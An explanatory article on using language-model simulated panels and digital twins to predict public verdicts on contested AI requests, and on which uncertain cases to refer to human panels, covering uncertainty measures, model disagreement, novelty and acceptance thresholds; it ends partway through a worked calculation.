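# Sending Uncertain Cases from Simulated Panels Back to Human Panels

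## What simulated panels do and why some cases go back to people

A simulated panel is a group of language-model respondents, each prompted or trained to answer questions as a member of some human population would. Social scientists and market researchers use such panels to get opinion data faster and more cheaply than surveys allow. AI developers could also use them when deciding how an AI system should handle contested moral and political requests. A developer may want these decisions to reflect public opinion, but asking the public about thousands of requests is slow and expensive. Simulated answers are close to human answers on some questions and far from them on others, so a mixed arrangement accepts the simulated answer where it looks reliable and sends the remaining cases to people.

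### Why people's verdicts serve as labels

One request that OpenAI put to a crowd was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" An assistant could only set out both sides, or it could weigh the evidence and reach a conclusion. Nobody can look up which response is better. A case is a question of this kind, on which someone wants a verdict.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI chose prompts for which the ideal behaviour might be subjective. It then compared people's rankings with those of a model that ranked the same responses by OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and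 conspiracy theories.

The same participants also wrote down what a good response should do. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released these criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*, and the criteria often conflict. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The criteria that participants endorsed include a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral, non-judgmental tone.

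Without an answer key, developers usually recruit a human panel to represent a population and use its verdicts as the labels for scoring the simulator. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), a comparison of human and model ethical judgments, treats the majority label as a practical point of comparison and not as moral truth. OpenAI did not treat its crowd's judgments as final either, and set aside some of the proposed changes on grounds of principle or feasibility. *Position* (2026), an essay against aligning AI to aggregate preferences, argues that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms in the past and that a legitimate process can still produce a bad norm. That seems right, but it bears more on what a developer should do with a verdict than on whether a simulator has predicted it correctly, which is an empirical question.

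The essay also objects, more convincingly, that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whoever happened to be recruited within the annotation budget. OpenAI's participants all read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. Labels from such a pool describe the public's preferences only to the extent that the pool is representative, and simulation afterwards cannot correct a skewed pool.

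### How to make a simulated panelist

The simplest method is a demographic prompt. The developer gives a language model an age, a gender, a race, a party and perhaps a few other attributes, and asks it to answer as a person with that profile. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) calls this a coarse representation because it stands for a segment of the population, not a particular person. A digital twin imitates one real person using that person's earlier answers. The persona text reproduced in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is a long list of survey questions, starting with region of residence and sex at birth, each with its answer options and the option the person picked. The model receives this list along with the new question.

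Most twin research in this area leans on one public dataset. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 people in the United States in four waves, for a little under two and a half hours each in total. The first three waves contained 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, along with classic experiments from behavioural economics and a pricing survey. The fourth wave repeated the experiments and the pricing survey, so the dataset also records how consistently people answer the same question twice. The researchers withheld those repeated items from the twins and asked the twins to predict them. For a yes-or-no item the accuracy score is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. For a numerical item it is

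accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of the scale.

The twins scored 71.72% on average, about 88% of the 81.72% that people scored against their own earlier answers. That ratio somewhat overstates the twins' performance, because random guessing scores 59.17%. The twins' margin over guessing is a little over half of people's margin.

Most of the withheld items were also unlike the cases that matter here, since they concerned things like sunk costs, lotteries and whether to buy a product at a given price. The twins did badly on the tasks that did involve politics. About 45% of the human respondents supported increased deportations, while 74.1% of the twins opposed them.

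All this personal detail may not help. *Funhouse Mirrors* tested twins from the same dataset on 164 outcomes, and Kinzinger and Hartmann report that accuracy was 74.8% with the full persona, 74.6% with 14 demographic variables, and 73.4% with no personal information. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the revised version of the study, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, the results were as follows:

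| Source of the prediction | Share of survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions, plus interview and survey | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

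A demographic prompt did barely better here than giving everyone the most popular answer, while rich self-reports added about twelve points. The contrast may have several causes, since the studies differ in model and scoring, but one plausible cause is the choice of questions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that many *Twin-2K-500* tasks have no obvious connection to the personal information in the twins' prompts. Attitudes to family, religion and government are plainly connected to such information. Contested requests to an AI system are probably closer to attitude questions than to pricing tasks, but none of these experiments tested such requests.

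Some simulators don't use a separate language model persona for each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) learns a small set of shared scoring functions and gives each annotator a list of weights over them, so adding a new juror takes only a handful of comparisons. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that uses no interviews or individual training records and aims to match the distribution of answers in a population rather than copy particular people.

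Even the richer methods can misrepresent the public as a whole. The Pew Research Center tested synthetic surveys made of digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that these surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The surveys also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

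### What counts as an error

Whether a simulated panel is right depends on whether it was meant to predict one person's verdict, the verdict share (the fraction of the panel that gives a particular verdict), or only the majority verdict.

Suppose that, of 100 people, 54 say the assistant should not end its response to the basic-income request with its own conclusion, and 46 say it should. The table compares three hypothetical simulators on this case.

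| Simulator | Output | People matched | Error in verdict share | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 54 no, 46 yes, dealt out to people at random | about 50 of 100 | none | right |
| Shifted | 47 no, 53 yes; seven people wrongly moved to yes | 93 of 100 | 7 points | wrong |
| Unanimous | 100 no | 54 of 100 | 46 points | right |

The shifted simulator captures differences between individuals by far the best, but it is the only one that would lead the developer to the wrong default. The shuffled simulator has a perfect verdict share but no information about who holds which view. Wang and colleagues use the same thought experiment to separate the two abilities. They add that a modest number of human answers can reveal and correct a common shift, but cannot add information about individuals to predictions that never contained any.

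Researchers on text annotation already score these targets separately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on tasks such as detecting irony and sarcasm, where readers disagree and reducing their labels to one loses much of what they said. In one track, entrants predicted the distribution of labels on each item, and the organisers measured how far each prediction was from the actual distribution. In the other, entrants predicted each annotator's label, and the organisers counted errors when the labels were yes-or-no.

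Accuracy on value-laden cases can depend on whether the target is an individual's preference or the crowd's aggregate ranking. In *CoVal*, Hitzig and colleagues turned the crowd's written criteria into a score for each response and tested the scores against fresh human rankings. Individual raters preferred the higher-scoring response in a pair a little over 60% of the time, while the same scores matched the crowd's aggregate ranking on about 75% of pairs. The scores didn't come from simulated panelists, but the difference should carry over to them, since averaging removes a good deal of the individual variation that a simulator would otherwise have to predict.

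A developer who must pick one default response mainly needs to know the majority verdict. The verdict share also shows how close the vote was, and a 54 to 46 split is weak support for any default. Individual verdicts matter when a twin answers for an identifiable person, and otherwise mostly because the share is calculated from them. With more than two options, even "the majority" becomes ambiguous, and Freedman shows that the voting rule and the make-up of the jury can each change which response wins.

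### The loop

The mixed arrangement runs as a cycle.

1. The developer puts every case to the simulated panelists and records their verdicts.
2. The developer scores each case for simulator doubt, meaning uncertainty about what the people would say (as distinct from a panel split, which is real disagreement among the people).
3. If the doubt is low enough, the developer accepts the simulated verdict. If not, the case goes to the human panel. This second route is referral.
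4. Members of the human panel judge the referred cases.
5. The developer uses their answers in place of the simulated ones, and also to correct estimates for cases that nobody judged.
6. The new answers go into retraining the simulator.
7. People audit a random sample of the cases on which the simulator was confident, since referral on its own would never bring a confident mistake to light.

*Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a closely related design, a repeated survey that people and language models answer together. The plan is to recruit participants and choose a model, decide which answers to collect and which to simulate, then correct the estimates, realign the model and validate it on unpublished data. The first pilot covered only recruitment. Of 1,201 respondents in Germany, 83% said they would probably join an ordinary panel and 69% a hybrid one. Those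 willing to join the hybrid panel had a more favourable attitude to AI than those who were not. If this pattern holds in practice, the people who supply the loop's labels will lean towards AI, which is a problem when the cases are about how AI should behave.

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built a small-scale version of the accept-or-refer step. Each of 88 crowd workers had a twin that answered social and political survey questions when its confidence was high enough and left the rest to the worker.

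Three signals can trigger a referral. The first is disagreement, either among the simulated panelists or between different models given the same case. Disagreement is easy to compute but also easy to misread, because a divided simulated panel may accurately reflect a divided public. Agreement can mislead as well. In one *Twin-2K-500* task, people decided whether to take a vaccine that carried a smaller risk of death than the flu it prevented. About 45% of people refused it, compared with 4% of their simulated twins. A process that referred cases only for disagreement would have accepted the twins' verdict, which matched the human majority but understated the share of refusals by about 41 points.

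A case may also go back to people when the model's confidence is low. A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and a low probability on the chosen answer suggests low confidence. Chan and colleagues relied on this signal.

The last is novelty, when a case looks unlike any for which the developer already has human answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) starts from a situation most developers would recognise, with past questions that have both human and model answers, new questions that have only model answers, and a limited budget for asking people. The past questions show where the model tends to go wrong, but they are little help in predicting its errors on a kind of request that nobody has asked people about before, however confident the model is.

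### A running example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 cases, each a contested request together with a proposed response from an AI system. A verdict is a yes or no on whether the response is acceptable. The simulator has 200 simulated panelists, so one pass over the cases produces 200,000 simulated verdicts at little cost. The developer also has a budget for 6,000 human judgments, each one person's verdict on one case. Collecting them would take 300 people if each person judged 20 cases, the most that anyone judged in OpenAI's study.

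Asking 200 people about every case would take 200,000 judgments. The budget covers 3% of that, or six judgments per case if spread evenly. For a randomly drawn group of n people and a true verdict share p, the standard error of the estimated share (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With six people and an evenly divided public, the standard error is about 20 percentage points, too large to tell a clear majority from a tie. Fifty people per case would reduce it to about 7 points, but the budget would then cover only 120 cases, and the other 880 would have only simulated verdicts.

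## Measuring the simulator's doubt

A developer with 6,000 human judgments to spread over 1,000 cases needs to know where human answers would change the result. A case can look uncertain because of a panel split (aleatoric uncertainty, in machine learning) or because of simulator doubt (epistemic uncertainty). Human answers reduce only simulator doubt, but most signals the developer can compute respond to both.

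### When a divided case needs no referral

Suppose the simulator predicts that half the public would find a response acceptable, and suppose it is right. If the developer refers the case to six people, the standard error is about 20 points, so a result of four to two is almost worthless. Asking all 300 members of the panel would bring the standard error down to about 3 points and yield the answer the developer already had. The developer still has to choose a default for a divided public, but another count of the same votes won't make that choice easier. (It might help to ask people why they disagree, but that is a different question from what their verdict is.)

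Now suppose the 50% is an average of two models, one predicting 5% approval and the other 95%. Asking six people would nearly settle which model is right. If the true share is 95%, at least five of the six will approve about 97% of the time, and if it is 5%, that result will practically never occur. Because the average prediction is 50% in both cases, a developer who looks only at how close it is to one half would give as much panel time to the real tie as to the case that six people could resolve.

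### Splitting the entropy

A standard formula separates the two situations. Entropy measures how unpredictable a verdict is. If a simulator predicts that a share p of people would say yes, the entropy of one person's verdict, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when everyone gives the same verdict and 1 when the public is evenly divided. With several simulators, the developer averages their predicted shares and takes the entropy of that average. This total has two parts:

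total entropy = average entropy within simulators + disagreement between them.

The developer finds the disagreement by computing the entropy of each simulator's prediction, averaging these entropies, and subtracting the average from the total. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, traces this decomposition to 1965 and describes it as standard in work on when to accept a model's prediction and when to ask for a label.

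*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why the average entropy within simulators corresponds to the panel split. If we take one simulator's prediction as the truth, there is no doubt about which simulator is right, so any remaining entropy must come from disagreement among the panelists. By the same reasoning, a single simulator that predicts a single share has no measurable doubt. The developer needs at least two simulators, and they should differ in something that could affect their predictions, such as the underlying model or the training data.

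| Predicted approval | Total entropy | Average within simulators | Disagreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

The top two rows show the two cases above. Total entropy is 1 bit in both, but only the 0.05 and 0.95 pair has disagreement worth paying to resolve.

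The other rows show that the measure does not suit every purpose. The disagreement score is about twelve times higher for predictions of 0.70 and 0.95, which imply the same majority, than for 0.45 and 0.55, which imply opposite ones. A developer who only wants the majority verdict would do better to check whether the predictions fall on different sides of 0.5. The low score for 0.45 and 0.55 still makes some sense, because six people could hardly tell those two shares apart, and doing so reliably would take nearly the whole panel of 300. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that the entropy measures behave incoherently in a number of settings, and that adding two parts to get a total may not be meaningful at all. It seems safest to use the disagreement score to rank cases and not to read much into its size.

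The formula takes a predicted share from each simulator, and the 200 simulated panelists in the running example together make up one simulator. A developer can easily make the mistake of treating each panelist as a separate simulator that answers yes or no. Every "within" term is then zero, because a definite yes or no has no entropy. A hundred yeses and a hundred noes count as a full bit of disagreement, and a correctly predicted tie goes to the top of the referral list. The same problem arises when a developer asks 13 different models for only a yes or no. If seven answer yes, the score is 0.996 bits, all of it disagreement, although all 13 might have predicted a share of 54% if asked for one.

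### Signals from a single model

The signal that takes the least compute is the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to each answer. The developer labels the two verdicts A and B, runs the prompt once and reads off the probabilities of the two letters. A probability of 0.6 on "acceptable" could be a forecast that 60% of people would accept the response, or 60% confidence that the typical person would. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* If 60% of people choose a label and a model picks that label with 100% confidence, the model is right about the majority, but its 100% is 40 points too high as a forecast of the share.

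Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to push token probabilities away from the share of people who choose each answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas to economic games, and scored how closely each model predicted the distribution of human answers. A score of 0 is as good as spreading the prediction evenly over the options, and 100 is a perfect match. In 13 models compared before and after tuning, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as human disagreement grew, and beyond a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24, the tuned models did worse than the untuned ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that rewards a single best response,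 which concentrates probability on one option.

Switching to untuned models would not fix this, because the best of them scored 15.9, compared with 40.8 for the best tuned model. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models scored higher, so current models probably do better. It is less clear whether the weakness on divided questions has gone away, because its suspected cause is the training objective.

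The next option is repeated sampling, in which the developer asks the same model the same question many times and uses the frequency of each answer as the predicted share of people who would give it. The variation comes from the random choice of words in one model and has no necessary connection with differences between people. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the connection on 2,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled for emotion. They drew 40 answers per comment from each of four models and compared the entropy of those answers with the entropy of the human labels. Each model's rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24, while a much smaller model trained on human labels for the same task reached 0.47. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, brought the share of each label somewhat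 closer to the human share but never raised any model's correlation above about 0.22.

On moral questions, sampled answers tend to collapse onto one verdict. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, and sampled as many model verdicts on each as there were human ones. The best individual models missed the human share by 25 points on average. They did well where commenters nearly all agreed, but on the most evenly divided dilemmas the error was about 34 points, often because the model returned "acceptable" almost every time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar collapse for dilemmas about who should receive a donated kidney. Reddit commenters are not a representative panel, but the pattern is worrying for this method because a model that repeats one verdict looks certain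 on the questions that most divide the public.

The alternative is to ask the simulator directly for a stated verdict share, with a question such as "What percentage of people would find this response acceptable?" Ni and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of the two methods. Their tasks were detecting hate speech, detecting emotions in posts, and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot responses. They tested 60 set-ups, combining five model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, prompts with and without worked examples, and stated or sampled shares. For each, they checked whether predicted variance rose and fell with human variance, and how far the predicted share was from the human one.

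Shares stated by the model tracked variance better than shares calculated from repeated samples in 95% of matched comparisons. On items where annotators were strongly divided, stated shares were closer to the human share in 98% of comparisons. Sampling was usually better at finding the majority label. The prompts help explain this, because Ni and colleagues asked the model for the most likely human label when sampling. If a model correctly identifies a 60% majority in all ten samples, its sampled share is 100%. A developer who needs both the majority label and the share would do better to ask for them separately.

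They also found that reasoning training with verifiable rewards, which uses problems such as mathematics and code where a program can check the answer, made models worse on divided items. On the strongly divided items, these models beat comparable models trained on human feedback in only 18% of comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped, but asking the human-feedback models to reason step by step helped in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples where the two kinds of model diverged. In 85% of them, output from the models trained on verifiable rewards focused on the annotation guideline as though everyone would apply it the same way, while output from the others addressed how people's backgrounds might differ.

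However, Hu and colleagues found that more reasoning brought no meaningful benefit and slightly lowered their best model's score. The effect of reasoning probably depends on what a model has learned to reason towards, so a developer should test the reasoning setting on cases like their own before relying on it.

One of Ni and colleagues' tasks, choosing between chatbot responses, is fairly close to judging how an AI system should answer a request. On that task, even the best stated-share set-up had a correlation of only 0.23 with human variance. Two small models trained on human labels had correlations near zero. They came closest to the human shares on the divided items, but that result is not very impressive, because Ni and colleagues defined divided items as those where the minority was between a third and a half. A model that answered "about half" every time would never be off by more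 than 17 points.

A developer can also train a model to estimate more accurately what share of people would choose a label. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this for sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. The model gives a label and a confidence between 0.5 and 1, and training rewards it for matching that confidence to the fraction of annotators who chose the label. They argue that methods built for factual questions don't carry over, because those methods treat all uncertainty as the chance of being wrong. This is a sensible way to predict panel splits, but it changes the meaning of low confidence, so that 0.5 becomes a forecast that people will be evenly divided. A loop that refers every low-confidence case to the human panel would then send it the ties that the model had learned to predict.

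### Why simulated panelists are too predictable

Another measure, which seems more natural for a simulated panel, is the spread of verdicts among its members. If 120 of 200 simulated panelists accept a response, the predicted share of human panelists who would accept it is 60%. This is again a prediction of how the human panel would split, and its accuracy depends on whether simulated panelists differ from one another in the way human panelists do, which the evidence suggests they don't.

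Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each describing one real participant in the European Social Survey by 31 attributes, including country, age, health and 21 personal values. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered 15 attitude questions for every persona, and Suchecki and Florès compared their answers with those of the real participants. They measured how much of the variation in answers the 31 attributes could predict, for both people and models. The table gives the averages, with the total variance of the human answers set to 1.

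| Source of answers | Predictable from the persona | Not predictable from the persona | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The persona accounts for two to three times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the human ones. The variation missing from the simulated answers is mostly the variation among people who share a profile. For example, two real women of the same age, country and declared values will often disagree about immigration, but their simulated counterparts usually won't. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

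Careless mistakes and passing moods would also make people's answers look less predictable. Suchecki and Florès calculated that such noise could explain the gap between people and GPT-5-mini only if it made up more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer, which seems implausible. Running the same persona again restores little of the missing variety. When they asked GPT-5-mini every question three times for 1,000 personas, the differences between runs amounted to 12% of the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained.

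The predicted split usually shows more agreement than there is among the public. On average, the most popular option drew about 46% of simulated answers, compared with 30% of human ones. When asked about their interest in politics, a third of human respondents chose "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. One in five human respondents chose "not at all interested", but almost no simulated respondents did.

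But simulated answers can also vary more than human ones, as they did on six of the 15 questions for Gemini and two for GPT-5-mini. The clearest example is the question of whether children should learn obedience and respect for authority. The personas happened to include how much the person values following rules, and this one attribute accounted for two-thirds of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. A simulated panel may therefore be polarised when a case closely matches something in the personas and nearly unanimous when nothing matches, whatever the public thinks.

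The choice of attributes also matters for accuracy. Hu and colleagues found that predictions got worse when models were asked to simulate a particular group instead of the general population. The score fell most for groups defined by religious practice, by about 10 points. The researchers had deliberately picked questions on which groups differ, so this is close to a worst case, but contested moral requests are often questions of that kind.

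Adding more simulated panelists does not fix any of this. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that when the survey company Verasight increased the number of simulated respondents in its own system from 500 to 5,000, the average error went from 6.8 to 6.7 points. The 200 panelists in the running example give a precise estimate of what the simulator predicts, but their spread contains no information about whether that prediction is right.

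### Disagreement among models and across wordings

To measure simulator doubt, the developer needs predictions that could differ for reasons unrelated to public opinion, and the obvious way to get them is to use different language models. The developer gives each model the same case, either asks it to state a share or runs a whole simulated panel on it, and computes the disagreement term. Combining models also improves the prediction a little. In Russo and colleagues' study, a council that pooled verdicts from many models missed the human share by 22 points on average, less than any single model did, but it still missed by about 30 points on the most divided dilemmas.

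The largest test of disagreement among models comes from political science. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) draws 100 texts from each of 14 published studies in which researchers had sorted texts into categories, for example by whether a speech concerns fiscal policy. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students coded every text independently, using the same written instructions. The paper measures disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. This is 0 when the models all agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided.

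In the seven studies where the human coders were more consistent, disagreement among the models averaged 0.075 on texts where the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they were split. In the other seven studies, the figures were 0.085 and 0.239. The 165 crowd workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. So greater disagreement among models tends to indicate texts that divide people.

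That makes it a good detector of panel splits, which is a problem for a developer who wants to use it to measure the simulator's doubt. The reason is probably the same as in the entropy example. Each model in this study answered only yes or no, so the results could not separate thirteen models that all treat a text as borderline from thirteen that are confident in opposite directions. Asking each model for a share should separate the two cases better, but Nakamura and colleagues did not test this. The separation will also be rough, because models state shares poorly on divided items.

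A developer can run a similar check with only one model by asking the same question in several ways that should mean the same thing ("is this response acceptable?", "should the assistant have answered like this?") and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) did this with moral scenarios, some with a clearly preferable action and some without. It measured the entropy of a model's choice when the question form was fixed and again when the form was picked at random. Subtracting the average fixed-form entropy from the random-form entropy leaves the part due to wording, which is the same decomposition as before with wordings in place of simulators. A large value is a reason not to trust the simulated verdict, because the prediction depends on an arbitrary choice of phrase. However, the value doesn't measure doubt alone, since Nakamura and colleagues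 found that for most models, small changes to the prompt altered the answer more often on texts where people disagreed.

Ni and colleagues conclude that models predict human disagreement badly, and Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models disagree where humans do, but the two groups measured different things. Ni and colleagues tested how well one model could state the size of a split on each item, and were most critical of the models where every item was divided. Nakamura and colleagues compared two groups of texts and found that the average disagreement among 13 models was higher in one of them. A signal can easily separate two groups on average and still be far off on most individual items. Ni and colleagues did find positive correlations on ordinary items, often between 0.2 and 0.45. Both results are consistent with a signal that is useful for ranking many cases but poor at predicting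 the size of the split on any one of them.

### Coding a text is not giving a verdict

The 14-study result may not carry over to contested requests. Coders apply someone else's rule, so when two careful coders disagree about whether a speech is about fiscal policy, either the speech or the rule is unclear, and a better rule can bring them to agree. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models' answers also moved closer to the coders' answers.

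People who disagree about whether an assistant should help with a request may fully understand the case but weigh it differently. The panel is meant to measure this kind of disagreement, which only an instruction telling people what to value would remove. Some disagreements come instead from missing facts, such as whether the user has permission to do what they describe, and a developer should fix those by rewriting the case before asking anyone.

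The human answer also has a different role in the loop. The developer wants to know what people would say, so a simulated verdict that differs from the panel's is wrong by definition, however well argued. In coding, a person and a model attempt the same task and either may be mistaken, so Nakamura and colleagues reasonably conclude that human labels should not automatically take precedence when the two disagree.

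Some evidence also suggests that models reach moral verdicts differently from people, which would weaken the link between their disagreements and ours. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* collected both verdicts and reasons for 500 moral questions. Models often matched the human majority while putting different weight on considerations such as harm, respect, promise-keeping and desert. Russo and colleagues extracted the values mentioned in explanations of verdicts and found that the ten most common accounted for 82% of mentions by models and 35% of mentions by people. If different models all draw on the same short list of values, they may agree on a case that divides people over a value outside the list. Nobody has repeated the 14-study comparison with moral verdicts from a representative panel, and until someone does, agreement among models is weaker evidence on contested requests than on coding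 tasks.

### Cases unlike any the panel has judged

Unlike the earlier signals, novelty is measured from the case itself rather than from the simulator's output. Developers usually measure it with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They embed the new case and every case with human answers, then measure the distance from the new case to its nearest neighbours. A large distance doesn't mean that the simulated verdict is wrong, because an unusual request may have an obvious answer.

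The best-known evidence that simulation gets worse on unfamiliar questions comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so gains if synthetic respondents fail. Morris and colleagues describe its attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. Verasight drew 1,000 simulated adults from census records, estimated their political attitudes from about 15,000 real interviews, and used GPT-5.4 to assign a probability to every answer. Across 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points. The error was 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections and 2.1 on approval of President Trump, about what one would expect from repeating a real poll of the same size. It rose to 11.0 points on a question about the federal budget and 12.8 on awareness of recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training.

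Verasight's explanation is that party, ideology and past vote almost determine the answers to the two easy questions, and that pollsters have published thousands of results on them. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only 16 questions and doesn't separate new issues from low-profile ones. The system missed support for making Washington, DC a state by 8.8 points, and unfamiliarity with recent events cannot explain that error because the issue is not new.

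Independent studies point in a similar direction, though they don't test quite the same thing. Hu and colleagues found that models predicted answers to standard survey questions best. The models did worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices, and often worse than an even guess on conspiracy beliefs. These results compare kinds of question rather than familiar and new questions, and some of the datasets in the weaker group are well known. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing novelty in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 moral scenarios from published psychology experiments, on which an earlier study had found an almost perfect correlation between model and human ratings, and changed a few words to alter the meaning. They then compared how people and models rated the original and new versions, using negative numbers for immoral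 acts and positive ones for moral acts.

| Original scenario and the change | People: before, after | GPT-4o-mini: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Pays debts before buying things for themselves → before buying food for their children | 2.56, −0.32 | 3.70, 3.81 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly neighbour could get in → an elderly mosquito | −2.36, 1.22 | −3.47, −3.28 |
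| Copied a classmate's answer sheet → a classmate's notes | −2.24, −1.27 | −3.80, −2.37 |

People's ratings changed with the meaning. The model's ratings hardly changed in three of these examples, though they did in the last. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from an earlier generation, and a current one would presumably handle the mosquito example better. The general problem is harder to dismiss because it also affects the novelty signal. "To shame him" and "to shave him" differ by one letter, and the two sentences would very likely have similar embeddings. If the panel had already judged the original, the distance measure would classify the new version as familiar and therefore safe.

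Contested requests often have this structure. Suppose the panel has judged a case where a user asks how to see the location of a partner's phone, and the next case is identical except that the phone belongs to the user's eight-year-old daughter. The texts are very similar, but the consideration that decides the verdict is new. The simulator's other signals may not help. In the debts example, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the new version had a standard deviation of only 0.06, so repeated sampling would have suggested near-certainty, but the human ratings had a standard deviation of 2.34.

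Comparing several models offers some protection, since Schröder and colleagues found that different models gave very different ratings to the new items. A developer can also use dates to flag cases that depend on events after the simulator's training, because an embedding might miss them. Neither check catches a new consideration that every model overlooks, which a developer can find only by collecting human answers to cases that looked safe.

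## Deciding which simulated verdicts to accept

A confidence score only ranks cases, so a developer also needs a cut-off to decide which simulated verdicts to accept. Under threshold referral, the developer accepts a simulated verdict if its confidence is above the cut-off and otherwise sends the case to the human panel. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage (fewer simulated verdicts are accepted) and, if the score is informative, lowers the error rate among the accepted verdicts.

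### Error against coverage

To choose a cut-off, the developer takes cases with both human and simulated verdicts, sorts them by confidence, and calculates the error among the most confident 10%, the most confident 20%, and so on. These figures form a curve of error against coverage. A good confidence score gives a curve that starts near zero and rises to the simulator's overall error at full coverage, while a useless score gives a flat curve.

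Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, compared human labels for three sets of texts with labels from GPT-4o, which also stated its confidence in each one. Dividing their error figures by coverage gives three points on each curve:

| Task | Confidence above 95% | Confidence above 90% | All labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline's stance on global warming | 3% wrong, 25% coverage | 16% wrong, 63% coverage | 25% wrong |
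| Political bias of a news article | 13% wrong, 8% coverage | 17% wrong, 18% coverage | 38% wrong |
| Misinformation | 4% wrong, 3% coverage | 14% wrong, 50% coverage | 19% wrong |

If stated confidence were accurate, fewer than 10% of the labels in the middle column would be wrong. The 95% cut-off also produced about four times as much error on political bias as on global warming. A developer therefore can't reuse a cut-off for another kind of case without checking it against human answers.

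### Digital twins that answer when confident

Chan and colleagues tested threshold referral with digital twins of 88 crowd workers. Each worker answered 25 demographic questions and 52 survey questions on topics such as immigration, the death penalty, health costs and terrorism. GPT-4o, acting as the worker's twin, then predicted answers to 43 more questions from the same surveys on a 7-point scale. The system accepted a prediction if the token probability of the predicted number was above 75%. To measure the error, the researchers also had the workers answer the accepted questions before showing them the twin's predictions.

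The system accepted 51.1% of the twins' answers. The mean error was 1.22 points over all 3,784 answers and 0.97 over the 1,933 accepted ones, which implies a mean error on the referred answers of

(3,784 × 1.22 − 1,933 × 0.97) / (3,784 − 1,933) ≈ 1.48.

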